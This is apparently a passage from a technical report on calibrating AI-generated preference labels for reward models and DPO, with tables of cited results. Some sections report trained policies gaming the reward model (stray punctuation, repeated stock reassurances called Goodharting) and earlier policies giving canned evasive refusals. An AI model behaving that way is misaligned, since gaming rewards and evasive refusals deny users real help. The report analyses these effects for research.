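Temperature scaling appears to transfer well, but these judges were very easy to improve. Their average Brier score before correction was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Even the best correction in the table only reduced it to 0.243. Most of the gain could therefore have come from moving extremely overconfident probabilities toward 0.5, which works on almost any task.

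Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the average scores of better judges. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299 and worsened by 0.018, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232 and worsened by 0.052. Fitting the scaling on 16 items from the new task instead improved their scores by 0.118 and 0.052, respectively. Using a correction fitted on another task therefore seems to become riskier as the labeler improves, although the Claude result comes from a single model.

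Platt scaling's added constant can fit the overall share of correct answers, which varies from task to task. This problem may not apply to preference labels, because when the responses in each pair are randomly ordered, response A wins about half the time on every task, so the constant should be close to zero. The temperature still depends on the task. Afrin and Shihab scored single answers, mostly against fixed rules, so their percentages are not failure rates for preference labels.

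Afrin and Shihab tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts the harm from transferring Platt scaling from one to the other. The correlation was 0.25 for one set of answers and 0.09 for another, and neither was clearly different from zero. They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or some assumption about it. Suppose a labeler gives the same probabilities on two new tasks, but the true probability is 0.25 on one and 0.75 on the other. Any correction that uses only the labeler's output must give the same number for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them.

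Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, provide related evidence from five datasets in which people and language models scored responses from 1 to 5. They used quantile matching, which replaces each judge score with the human score at the same rank. If 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 60% of human scores are 3 or lower, a judge's 4 becomes a 3. In symbols, with $F_J$ and $F_H$ for the cumulative distributions of judge and human scores,

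$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\bigl(F_J(j)\bigr).$$

This reduced the median error relative to the human score by 31%, to 0.53 points. Subasic and colleagues fitted and tested each correction within one dataset, so they did not directly test whether corrections transfer to other datasets. But none of the methods they compared worked well on BiGGen Bench, which combines nine capabilities and gives each item its own scoring instructions. They recommend a separate correction for each task.

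Quantile matching is less suitable for preference labels than these results suggest. It gives the judge's scores the same spread as human scores, even if the two are only loosely related. The median rank correlation between them was 0.49, both before and after correction. Suppose the judge's scores and human scores have the same spread and a linear correlation of 0.5. When the judge scores two responses 2 points apart, their human scores differ by only 1 point on average, but quantile matching keeps the gap at 2. A label computed from that gap would be overconfident.

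### How many human labels are enough?

The number of human labels needed depends mostly on how much the correction has to learn. The table lists how many labels these studies used and what that many human judgments would cost at one dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate.

| Correction | Labels used | Cost at $1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual or batch calibration | none | $0 |
| Temperature scaling | 16 per task | $16 |
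| Quantile matching | 100 to 200 per task | $100 to $200 |
| Learned confidence ranking | about 3,000 per dataset | $3,000 |
| Linear probe | about 10,000 preference pairs | $10,000 |
| Retraining the labeler | 50,000 votes | $50,000 |

Sixteen human labels are probably too few to calibrate a labeler that is already reasonable. If people agree with it on 78% of pairs, an estimate of that rate from 16 pairs has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With 200 pairs, the standard error falls to 3 points, and the corresponding margin of 1.27 has a standard error of 0.17. More labels bring diminishing returns when there is only one number to fit. Subasic and colleagues found a similar pattern for scores, where stopping after 200 labels gave a median error only 5% to 6% above the best point in each run.

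AI feedback still saves most of the human labeling if the developer collects a few hundred human labels. In Bai and colleagues' dataset, 200 labels would have equaled about 0.1% of the AI comparisons, and separate samples of 200 for each of ten kinds of prompt would have equaled 1.1%. The developer would need to collect new labels and refit the probabilities during training, because the policy's responses change and the new pairs may be harder for the labeler, but the number of human labels would remain small.

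Retraining the labeler on human votes is harder to justify. Fifty thousand votes are more than a third of the number of human comparisons that Bai and colleagues used for helpfulness, and a developer who had them could train the reward model on them directly. The expense makes sense if the labeler will label millions of pairs of the same kind. Li and colleagues avoid the cost by using Gemini, but Gemini's errors about human judgments then carry over into the labels. Temperature scaling alone produced much of the improvement, so a developer should probably try it first.

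When the labeler applies a constitution, the developer also has to decide what to ask the annotators. Asking which response they like better fits the labels to their own preferences, even when the principle is about something else. If they instead judge which response better follows the principle, their votes measure how clearly it applies to each pair. A temperature fitted to those votes adjusts how strongly the labeler's verdicts count without changing the verdicts.

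## What the reward model learns from label probabilities

Even a well-corrected label affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. If the reward model were trained on one pair alone, the margin between its two scores would end at the value that best fits the label. In practice, training stops earlier and also fits the same weights to thousands of other pairs, so the actual margin may differ.

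### Three pairs during training

In each of three invented pairs, the labeler prefers response A. In the clear case, 95% of people prefer A, and the labeler gives it a probability of 0.95. In the near-tie, 55% of people prefer A, and the labeler gives it 0.55. In the confident mistake, only 20% of people prefer A, but the labeler gives it 0.95.

Suppose each margin starts at zero and can move freely. Training in small steps raises the margin $m$ at a rate of $p - \sigma(m)$, the gradient with its sign reversed. For a hard label, $p = 1$, and solving the equation gives

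$$m + e^m = 1 + t,$$

where $t$ is the amount of training, in units that would raise the margin by 1 if the rate stayed at 1. The margin never stops growing, but once it is large, ten times as much training adds only about 2.3. With a soft label, it levels off at the label's log-odds. Each cell in the table gives the margin after 10, 100 and 1,000 units.

| Pair | Hard label | Labeler's probability | Clamped to 40–60% | Margin that people's votes justify |
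|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 2.18, 4.57, 6.90 | 1.90, 2.93, 2.94 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Near-tie | 2.18, 4.57, 6.90 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Confident mistake | 2.18, 4.57, 6.90 | 1.90, 2.93, 2.94 | 0.37, 0.41, 0.41 | −1.39 |

Hard labels treat all three pairs alike. The labeler's probabilities keep the near-tie's margin small but don't distinguish the mistake from the clear case, because the labeler was equally sure of both. The clamp cuts the margins of both to about a seventh of their size.

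The effect of soft labels also depends on the amount of training. After 10 units, the clear case has a margin of 1.90 with the soft label and 2.18 with the hard one, while the near-tie has margins of 0.18 and 2.18. In a short training run, soft labels therefore change the margins of close pairs most.

Developers can limit how much the margin grows under hard labels by stopping training early or penalizing large margins. With a penalty of $0.05\,m^2$, for example, the margin settles at 1.63, but it does so for all three pairs because their hard labels are identical. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models for two to three passes through the data, until the training loss and accuracy leveled off.

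### Learning from many similar pairs

A reward model's training data rarely repeats a pair, but it contains many similar pairs, and the model tends to give them similar margins. This lets the model recover from some labeling errors.

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand pairs in which one response makes a factual error, and annotators miss the error at random 25% of the time. The labels average 0.75 for the correct response, so the reward margin that best fits them is 1.10, with a standard error of 0.07. A reward model trained on a single such pair would learn to prefer the wrong response 25% of the time. With ten pairs, the chance that most of the labels are wrong is only 2%. The random errors make the margin smaller than it should be, but the reward model still ranks the correct response first.

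Suppose an AI labeler never detects invented citations and, in each of a thousand pairs, gives the response that contains one a 0.95 probability of being better. The reward model then learns a margin of 2.94 in favor of the worse response, and another thousand pairs labeled the same way would not correct the error.

A reward model can learn a labeling error if it can predict the error from the text it reads. It can therefore learn a labeler's preference for long responses, while position bias mostly acts as noise because the text doesn't predict it. For a reward model too small to recognize invented citations, errors about them would also act partly as noise.

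### Accuracy on human preferences

Lee and colleagues compared reward models trained on human labels with ones trained on AI labels, testing both on human preferences that were in neither training set. The table shows how often each model scored the human-preferred response higher.

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 |
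| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 |

The two summary models started from different checkpoints. The gap was 6.3 points when both started from the same base model and 4.5 points when both started from a version already trained to summarize. The test sets for the two dialogue tasks held only about 2,000 pairs each, so each percentage has a standard error of about one point or more, and the gap for harmlessness is fairly uncertain.

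These figures measure ranking only. Multiplying every score by ten would leave them unchanged but make every margin ten times larger. If the summary model trained on AI labels gave every pair the same margin, a margin of 1.06 would match its accuracy of 74.2%. A margin of 3.89 on every pair would leave the accuracy the same but produce an ECE of 0.24. Lee and colleagues do not report which case their model is closer to.

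The result for human labels suggests that learning from many similar pairs works. Two annotators agree on an estimated 73% to 77% of the summary pairs, but the reward model matched held-out annotators on 79.3%. A model can do this by learning the majority's preference without the random errors of a single annotator. If opinion split 85 to 15 on every pair, a perfect model of the majority would match a random annotator 85% of the time.

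The evidence on AI labels is mixed. The next table compares labeler agreement with the accuracy of the reward model trained on the labels.

| Labels | Labeler agreement | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, large labeler, basic prompt without reasoning | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| Summaries, large labeler, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% |
| Summaries, extra-small labeler, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% |
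| Helpfulness, large labeler, best prompt | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness, large labeler, best prompt | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The columns come from different sets of pairs, and for summaries the labeler's pairs were ones on which the human annotator was confident, so small differences between the columns mean little. Still, the reward model trained on the extra-small labeler's labels was more accurate than the labeler itself. The labeler's strong position bias may explain this. Swap averaging should have moved many of its labels close to 0.5, where they count fully toward labeler agreement but have little effect on the reward model's training.

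More surprisingly, the first two rows show that labels without reasoning agreed with people slightly less often but produced a reward model that was 3.7 points more accurate, although the trained policies ranked in the opposite order. The reward model result would fit if the direct labels kept information about the strength of preferences that reasoning removed. But the prompts also differed in their instructions, and Lee and colleagues do not report how extreme either set of labels was, so the result is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of label strength.

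### Are AI labels low in noise and high in bias?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. The distinction matters because a reward model can average out noise but not bias.

In a hypothetical comparison, human labels are right 75% of the time on every kind of pair, with random errors, while AI labels are always right on 90% of kinds and always wrong on the other 10%. An AI label is more likely to be right on average. Yet with enough data, a reward model trained on the human labels ranks every kind of pair correctly, while one trained on the AI labels ranks 10% of kinds incorrectly.

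Lee and colleagues' results for summaries fit this pattern. The large labeler agreed with people about as often as two annotators agree with each other, but the reward model trained on its labels still did worse than the one trained on human labels. If the labeler's errors had been random, the two reward models should have performed more similarly. This inference is weaker because the labeler was probably less accurate on pairs outside the high-confidence sample. The held-out preferences also came from the same source as the human training labels, so any bias those annotators share counts as correct on this test. Lee and colleagues point out that the shared source gives the model trained on human labels a natural advantage.

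Whether the labels have low noise also depends on how the developer produces them. Randomly sampled rationales, a random principle for each pair and position bias all add noise. A developer can remove much of it by using greedy decoding, one fixed principle and one fixed response order, but these choices turn some of the noise into bias.

Calibration changes how strongly the reward model learns a wrong preference, but it usually doesn't change which response the model prefers. If the labels wrongly favor responses with invented citations, clamping the labels reduces the reward margin, but the model still prefers those responses. To reverse the preference, a developer needs human judgments on that kind of pair and a correction that can move a label across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do.

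Clamping can, however, change which response the reward model prefers when the dataset also contains better labels for similar pairs. Suppose 70% of the labels for pairs like the confident mistake come from the AI labeler and 30% come from people, of whom 20% prefer A. If the AI labels stay at 0.95, the average label is 0.725 and the reward model learns a margin of 0.97 for A. If a clamp lowers them to 0.6, the average falls to 0.48, and the human votes are enough to make the model slightly prefer B. This can't happen if people label only helpfulness prompts and the AI labels only harmlessness prompts, unless the two sets overlap.

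Reward models can favor confident wording, a bias that is easy to confuse with the effects of miscalibrated labels. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) reported that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. A response that ends with "I am 95% sure" may then beat the same response ending with "I am 40% sure", even if the answer is wrong. This report instead uses "overconfidence" to describe the label's probability. A labeler with perfectly calibrated labels could still produce a reward model that favors confident wording if the people it predicts like confident answers, and a labeler indifferent to tone could still give 0.98 where 0.7 is right.

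### Smoothing labels according to confidence

The clamp and ordinary label smoothing apply the same rule to every pair. In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed confidence-aware label smoothing, which smooths labels more on contested pairs. But most pairs have only one label, which isn't enough to tell how contested they are.

The method groups pairs by the probability that the model in training currently gives to its preferred response. In each group, it tracks how often the label has differed from the model's preference and uses that frequency as the smoothing rate. If labels have differed on 30% of the pairs where the model gave its preferred response a probability of about 0.8, the next hard labels in that group become 0.7. Each group's rate starts at a preset value and is updated after every batch. This adds almost no computation, because training already computes the model's probabilities.

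The result is deliberately underconfident. Huang and colleagues prove that if people prefer A with probability $q > 0.5$, the model's probability settles at

$$1 - 2q + 2q^2 = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

For $q = 0.9$ this gives 0.82 instead of 0.9, and the margin is 1.52 instead of 2.20. For $q = 0.7$ it gives 0.58 instead of 0.7, and the margin is 0.32 instead of 0.85. The right-hand form of the expression is the probability that two randomly chosen people agree. The values shrink because hard labels from people already disagree with the majority in a share $1-q$ of cases, and smoothing them at that same rate counts the disagreement twice. Huang and colleagues regard the more conservative outcome as an advantage because it stabilizes training and helps prevent overfitting.

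In simulations with known true probabilities, setting the smoothing rate to $1-q$ for $q > 0.5$ gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. The full method was then used with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, to train language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. GPT-4 and a separate reward model both preferred the resulting responses more often than those from DPO with a fixed smoothing rate. For the smaller model, this held at three starting rates. These tests measured win rates, not whether the models' implied probabilities matched people's preferences.

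The method seems less suited to AI labels with systematic errors. It counts disagreements between the reward model and the labels, and people's opinions enter only through the labels. If a labeler always prefers responses with invented citations, the reward model soon learns to predict those labels. Disagreements then become rare, the smoothing rate falls toward zero, and the wrong labels are treated as almost hard labels.

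### Several reward models for one split of opinion

A single reward model expresses a 70 to 30 split as a margin of 0.85 and still ranks the majority's choice first. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training a small set of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people. If the models have weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that sum to one, the set's probability for A is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

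$$\hat p = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)].$$

The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, $\hat p$ equals the share of people who prefer A. Halpern and colleagues measure the error as the average squared difference between the two, which is stricter than ECE because errors on different pairs cannot cancel.

A set of reward models can also fit labels that a single model cannot. In the first section, a labeler gave 0.7 for each of A over B, B over C and A over C, and no single set of scores could match all three. Ten equally weighted reward models can match them if four rank the responses A, B, C, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, C, A, because each preference then holds in exactly seven of the ten models.

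The number of models can be small in theory. If a developer picked $k$ people at random and built a reward model with each person's preferences, the expected squared error would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, the typical error would be no more than 10 percentage points. The proof shows only that such a set exists, since nobody observes a person's full preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

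Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares as soft labels and each later model on the remaining error, refitting all the weights after each addition. They use squared error instead of cross-entropy and train eight models per dataset, all based on Llama-3-8B, for one pass through the data each.

| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair (average) | Source of votes | Average share for the majority's choice |
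|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | people | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | reward models | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | people | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | people | 84% |

On all four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The single model had to give its preferred response a probability of 1, so on a pair that splits 75 to 25 its squared error is at least 0.0625. An ordinary reward model with a margin of 1.10 would assign a probability of 0.75 and have no error. The experiment shows that a few models can represent disagreement better than one model limited to probabilities of 0 and 1. It does not show whether they can do so better than one reward model trained on soft labels. Halpern and colleagues ignore the size of the margins because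 they expect a trained policy to depend mainly on which response scores higher.

PersonalLLM is the closest of the four datasets to RLAIF, since its votes come from reward models with different objectives. A developer could also replace the vote share with a labeler's soft label, but this makes sense only if the label estimates the share of people who prefer A. If the labeler is instead 60% sure that the first of two proofs is the sound one, the method would give 40% of the weight to reward models that prefer the second, treating the labeler's uncertainty as a minority opinion.

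Halpern and colleagues also point out that many human datasets record only the majority's choice when several annotators judge a pair. If seven of ten people prefer A, the reward model is trained on a label of 1 instead of 0.7. Human labels avoid overconfidence only if the dataset keeps the individual votes or the share of annotators who chose each response.

### Human and synthetic soft labels for images

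When soft labels improve a model, it is hard to tell why, because collecting several votes per item both adds information about disagreement and corrects some wrong labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two effects, though in image classification rather than preferences or language.

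The researchers used ordinary handwritten digits and ambiguous images that a neural network had made by blending two digits. The ambiguous images came with labels derived from another model's probabilities. They recruited 480 annotators, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, with an average of six annotators per image. The most popular human answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the ambiguous images and about 3% of the ordinary digits.

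The researchers then trained small neural networks on the original labels, on hard labels for the most popular human answer, and on soft labels from all the annotators. The hard and soft human labels have the same top answer, so comparing the networks trained on them shows the effect of softness alone. The table gives the results for one network, LeNet, on ambiguous images. KL divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the annotators' and is zero for a perfect match.

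| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous images | Accuracy, contested images | KL divergence, unanimous images | KL divergence, contested images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated | 77.7% | 56.3% | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| Human, hard | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| Human, soft | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Compared with hard labels for the same winners, soft labels nearly halved the KL divergence where annotators disagreed but hardly changed it where they agreed. On unanimous images, correcting the winner raised accuracy by 14.8 points, and softening the label added another 4.0.

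A network can learn the systematic errors in its training labels. When Pavlovic and colleagues tested the LeNet trained on the model-generated labels, it matched other labels of the same kind on 88.0% of the contested images but matched human answers on only 56.3%. A developer who checks a reward model only against held-out AI labels could miss a similar failure.

Pavlovic and colleagues warn that their findings cover only one way of generating synthetic labels and may not carry over to language tasks. They also used networks far smaller than a reward model, partly to prevent memorization. A large reward model could memorize individual labels more easily, which might make the choice between hard and soft labels matter more.

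The same design would work for AI preference labels. A developer would keep the labeler's verdicts fixed, train one reward model on its probabilities and another on the winners alone, and check both models' accuracy and probabilities against the votes of several people. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on soft AI labels but measured only accuracy. They also changed the labeler's prompts along with the labels. Halpern and colleagues measured calibration but did not train a matching model on hard labels. The three human datasets in their experiment already contain the votes this test would need.

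## Effects on the trained policy

How much reinforcement learning changes the policy depends on the reward model's margins and on how strongly the developer penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

For a prompt $x$, let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the policy and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

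$$E_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the policy matches the starting model and grows as the policy drifts away from it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Lee and colleagues include the penalty because a policy can otherwise drift toward unnatural text that the reward model scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Even with the penalty, their trained summarizers often added stray periods or spaces at the end of summaries, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to people.

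If every reward is multiplied by a constant $k$, the objective becomes

$$k\,E[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} = k\left(E[r] - \frac{\beta}{k}\, D_{\text{KL}}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards by $k$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty by $k$, because scaling the whole objective does not change which policy is best. If a reward model fitted its labels exactly, replacing every 0.6 with 0.98 would raise the reward margins 9.6-fold, from 0.41 to 3.89, which is equivalent to cutting the penalty to about a tenth. Real reward models do not fully reach the best-fitting margins, so the actual change would probably be smaller.

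Temperature scaling with a temperature of 3 divides every label's log-odds by 3. This also divides every best-fitting margin by 3, which has the same effect on the policy as tripling $\beta$. A developer who already tunes $\beta$ by looking at the policy's responses may therefore gain little from temperature scaling. The two are not equivalent when the reward model averages conflicting labels for similar pairs, or when the dataset also contains human labels that are not rescaled.

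The best policy under this objective has a simple form. For two responses with margin $m$,

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{m}{\beta}.$$

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, a label of 0.7 leads to a policy that gives A 70% of the time, counting only A and B. Smaller penalties exaggerate the preference. Lee and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05 but also multiplied the reward by $1-\beta$, so their penalty in the formula above is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, which multiplies each margin by 19. At the optimum, a label of 0.6 then multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2,200, and a label of 0.98 by about $10^{32}$.

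Either factor is enough to make a policy that started with even odds choose A nearly always, but the larger one can also make much rarer responses common. Labels of 0.6 would make a style of answer that the starting model uses about once in 2,200 replies as common as the alternative, while labels of 0.98 could do the same for a style the starting model would practically never use. Training stops long before such an optimum, but this suggests how overconfident labels could have led to the more extreme responses that Bai and colleagues saw without clamping.

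### When the scale cancels

Some training methods remove the scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and, in its usual form, divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 10, 20 and 30. A uniform change of scale therefore has no effect on the policy.

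Normalizing each prompt separately also removes information that calibrated labels are supposed to provide. With two responses per prompt, the normalized rewards are always 1 and −1, whether the margin was 0.20 or 2.94, so the near-tie and the clear case from the previous section would influence the policy equally. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts instead preserves the near-tie's smaller influence. Neither method can recover differences that are missing from the labels, for example if the labeler gave 0.98 on both pairs.

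Optimizers such as Adam adjust for the size of the gradient, so larger rewards don't necessarily make the policy learn faster. Larger rewards still change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because the optimizer adjusts their combined gradient.

### Harsh replies and stock phrases

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better response at each turn. The policy trained on chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct labels. Overconfident harmlessness labels could produce this pattern, but Bai and colleagues clamped the chain-of-thought labels, so they probably gave a weaker training signal than many of the direct ones.

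All the reinforcement learning runs used the same hyperparameters. Weaker harmlessness labels alone should have made the policy less harmless. The policy's harmlessness is more likely due to the better verdicts of a labeler that reasoned first, although the labeler's RLHF training and different prompt format may also have contributed. Clamped labels were evidently strong enough to train a harmless policy. This is less surprising if the KL penalty was as weak as the one Lee and colleagues used, because even a margin of 0.41 would then have a large effect.

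Bai and colleagues found that with too much training, their policies gave overly harsh replies to some harmful prompts and repeated stock reassurances in others, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In one example, a user asks whether white people are superior. The policy clearly rejects the idea, then tells the user that they are valued and that it is there to listen. The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

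Label confidence can explain how quickly and how far a policy moves toward such phrases, but not why the reward model favors them. Suppose people prefer replies that end with a reassurance by 55 to 45, and the labeler gives a calibrated 0.55. If the starting model ends 10% of its replies this way, the best policy under Lee and colleagues' penalty does so 83% of the time. With an overconfident label of 0.95, it almost always does. Calibration reduces the effect, but even with accurate labels, reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can make the policy use the preferred ending far more often than people choose it.

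Human labels caused a similar problem. Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often gave canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". Their harmlessness ratings fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this happened because the policies were becoming more evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers in the training data, but Anthropic instructed raters in the later comparison to prefer a thoughtful answer to an equally harmless evasive one.

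Two other details in the paper suggest that the causes go beyond label confidence. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive responses seemed to improve the policy, and such a change affects which response is preferred as well as how strongly. Bai and colleagues also note that their reward models' scores become less calibrated at high values. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward high scores, so after enough training many of its responses will have unreliable scores, even if the original labels were well calibrated.

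### Lee and colleagues' two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of policies trained on two different sets of AI labels, the summary labels from the previous section. The table adds people's choices between the resulting policies.

| Measure | Basic prompt, no reasoning | Detailed prompt, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler agreement | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model accuracy | 77.9% | 74.2% |
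| Share of people's choices between the two policies | 41% | 59% |

The labels with reasoning led to a less accurate reward model but a better policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that reward model accuracy may not reflect how useful a reward model is for training, and that developers should judge it by the policy it produces. They also caution that two policies are too few to draw definite conclusions about labeler agreement.

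The experiment provides even less evidence about calibration, which it did not measure for either set of labels. Reasoning usually makes labels more extreme, so the better policy probably came from the more overconfident labels. But the preferred response also differs between the two sets on some pairs. Based on the agreement rates alone, this could happen on anywhere from 2% to 46% of the pairs used to measure agreement. Better choices of the preferred response might have outweighed the harm from overconfidence. More extreme labels could also have helped by weakening the effective KL penalty, if the penalty was too strong for the other policy.

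The way Lee and colleagues chose their final policies may have hidden some of the damage from overconfident labels. From each training run, they picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare the checkpoints' responses with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. They could therefore still have chosen a good earlier checkpoint from a run that went wrong late in training.

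Summary length also complicates the results, since people may prefer longer summaries. The main policy trained on AI labels wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length reduced its win rate over the starting model from 71% to 59%. Lee and colleagues report a similar conclusion after adjusting the comparison of the two label sets for length.

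In their other results, label quality was only loosely connected to policy quality. The extra-small labeler agreed with people far less often than the large one, but the policy trained on its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large model's labels. The difference was not statistically significant, and swap averaging may partly explain why it was so small. For harmlessness, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels. Yet raters judged 88% of its policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting model.

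### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the policy's own probabilities define a margin:

$$h = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right).$$

Let A be the response the labeler prefers, with a probability $p$ of at least 0.5. Ordinary DPO ignores $p$ and minimizes $-\log\sigma(h)$, the hard-label loss from the first section. Conservative DPO uses the soft-label loss instead, with $h$ in place of $m$. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes geometric DPO, which multiplies the margin inside the hard-label loss by $2p-1$:

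$$L_{\text{geometric}} = -\log\sigma\bigl((2p-1)\,h\bigr).$$

All three methods raise the probability of A relative to B in proportion to a weight. A negative weight pushes the policy back toward B. The table applies the paper's formulas to labels of 0.55 and 0.95, and each cell lists the weights at $h = 0$, 1 and 3, in that order.

| Method | Weight | Label of 0.55 | Label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
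| DPO | $1-\sigma(h)$ | 0.50, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.27, 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | $p-\sigma(h)$ | 0.05, −0.18, −0.40 | 0.45, 0.22, 0.00 |
| Geometric DPO | $(2p-1)\bigl(1-\sigma((2p-1)h)\bigr)$ | 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.45, 0.26, 0.06 |

Conservative and geometric DPO initially give each pair the same weight, but conservative DPO then uses the label as a target. For a label of 0.55, it stops raising the margin $h$ at 0.20 and lowers it if training on other pairs has pushed it higher. Geometric DPO uses the label to set how much the pair counts. It raises the margin of this near-tie weakly but never lowers it, and its loss has no finite minimum for any label above 0.5.

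If a labeler gives 0.95 where 0.55 is correct, the target margin in conservative DPO rises from 0.20 to 2.94. In geometric DPO, the pair starts with nine times the weight it should have. Ordinary DPO is unaffected because it treats every label as certain.

### Better label fit, worse text

The geometric DPO experiments come close to a controlled test of soft labels. A large PaLM 2 model labeled the pairs with swap averaging. The researchers derived the hard labels for ordinary DPO from the resulting probabilities, so every method treated the same response in each pair as preferred. Ordinary and conservative DPO also used the same $\beta$, so they differed mainly in whether the labels were hard or soft.

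Labels for standard datasets were mostly either close to 0.5 or above 0.95. To get more moderate labels, the researchers paired the winning responses with new ones from PaLM 2 and created a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for seeing a movie. They then trained extra-small PaLM 2 policies. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat reference responses from the large PaLM 2 model.

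| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plans | Plans, only labels below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.2% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.6% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 86.9% |

Conservative DPO, which uses soft labels as targets, produced a worse policy than ordinary DPO on plans and helpfulness but made little difference on the other two tasks. The gap was largest when the dataset contained only moderate labels. In that case, ordinary DPO won against GPT-4's reference plans 66.2% of the time, and conservative DPO won 35.7% of the time. The two methods performed about equally on the original pairs, where most labels were close to a tie or near-certain.

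Yet conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting the labeler's preferences. Ordinary DPO identified the preferred plan in 94.0% of pairs like those in training, but in only 61.6% of pairs where one plan came from GPT-4 and 66.3% where one came from GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO was more accurate on these unfamiliar pairs, even though it wrote worse plans. The paper calls this an objective mismatch. A policy that reproduces the label probabilities may keep most of its probability on common but mediocre responses, and greedy decoding then picks one of them.

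A simulation in the same paper illustrates the mismatch, using 100 possible actions whose rewards vary linearly and training data concentrated around two of them. A model trained with the conservative loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favored the low-reward peak in the data. The other two losses moved the policy toward higher rewards.

The simulation result may reflect too strong a penalty, so it doesn't necessarily show that accurate probabilities are bad for training. The simulation computed each policy as the data distribution multiplied by $\exp(r)$, which corresponds to a penalty of $\beta = 1$. The reward-scale calculation shows that the same accurate rewards would overcome the peak in the data if $\beta$ were smaller. The language model results may have a similar explanation. Conservative DPO used the same $\beta$ as ordinary DPO, whose margins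 can grow without limit. The reported search over $\beta$ on plans covered only ordinary and geometric DPO, so conservative DPO might have done better with a weaker penalty.

The comparison with geometric DPO is harder to interpret, because it used a $\beta$ of 0.3 on every task except summaries, where the others used 0.1. The researchers ran each setting with only one random seed. They also used the same large PaLM 2 model to label the training pairs and judge the results, so a policy could win by learning that model's biases. The model agreed with people on 81.3% of plan comparisons, which somewhat supports the results but does not show that its probabilities were calibrated.

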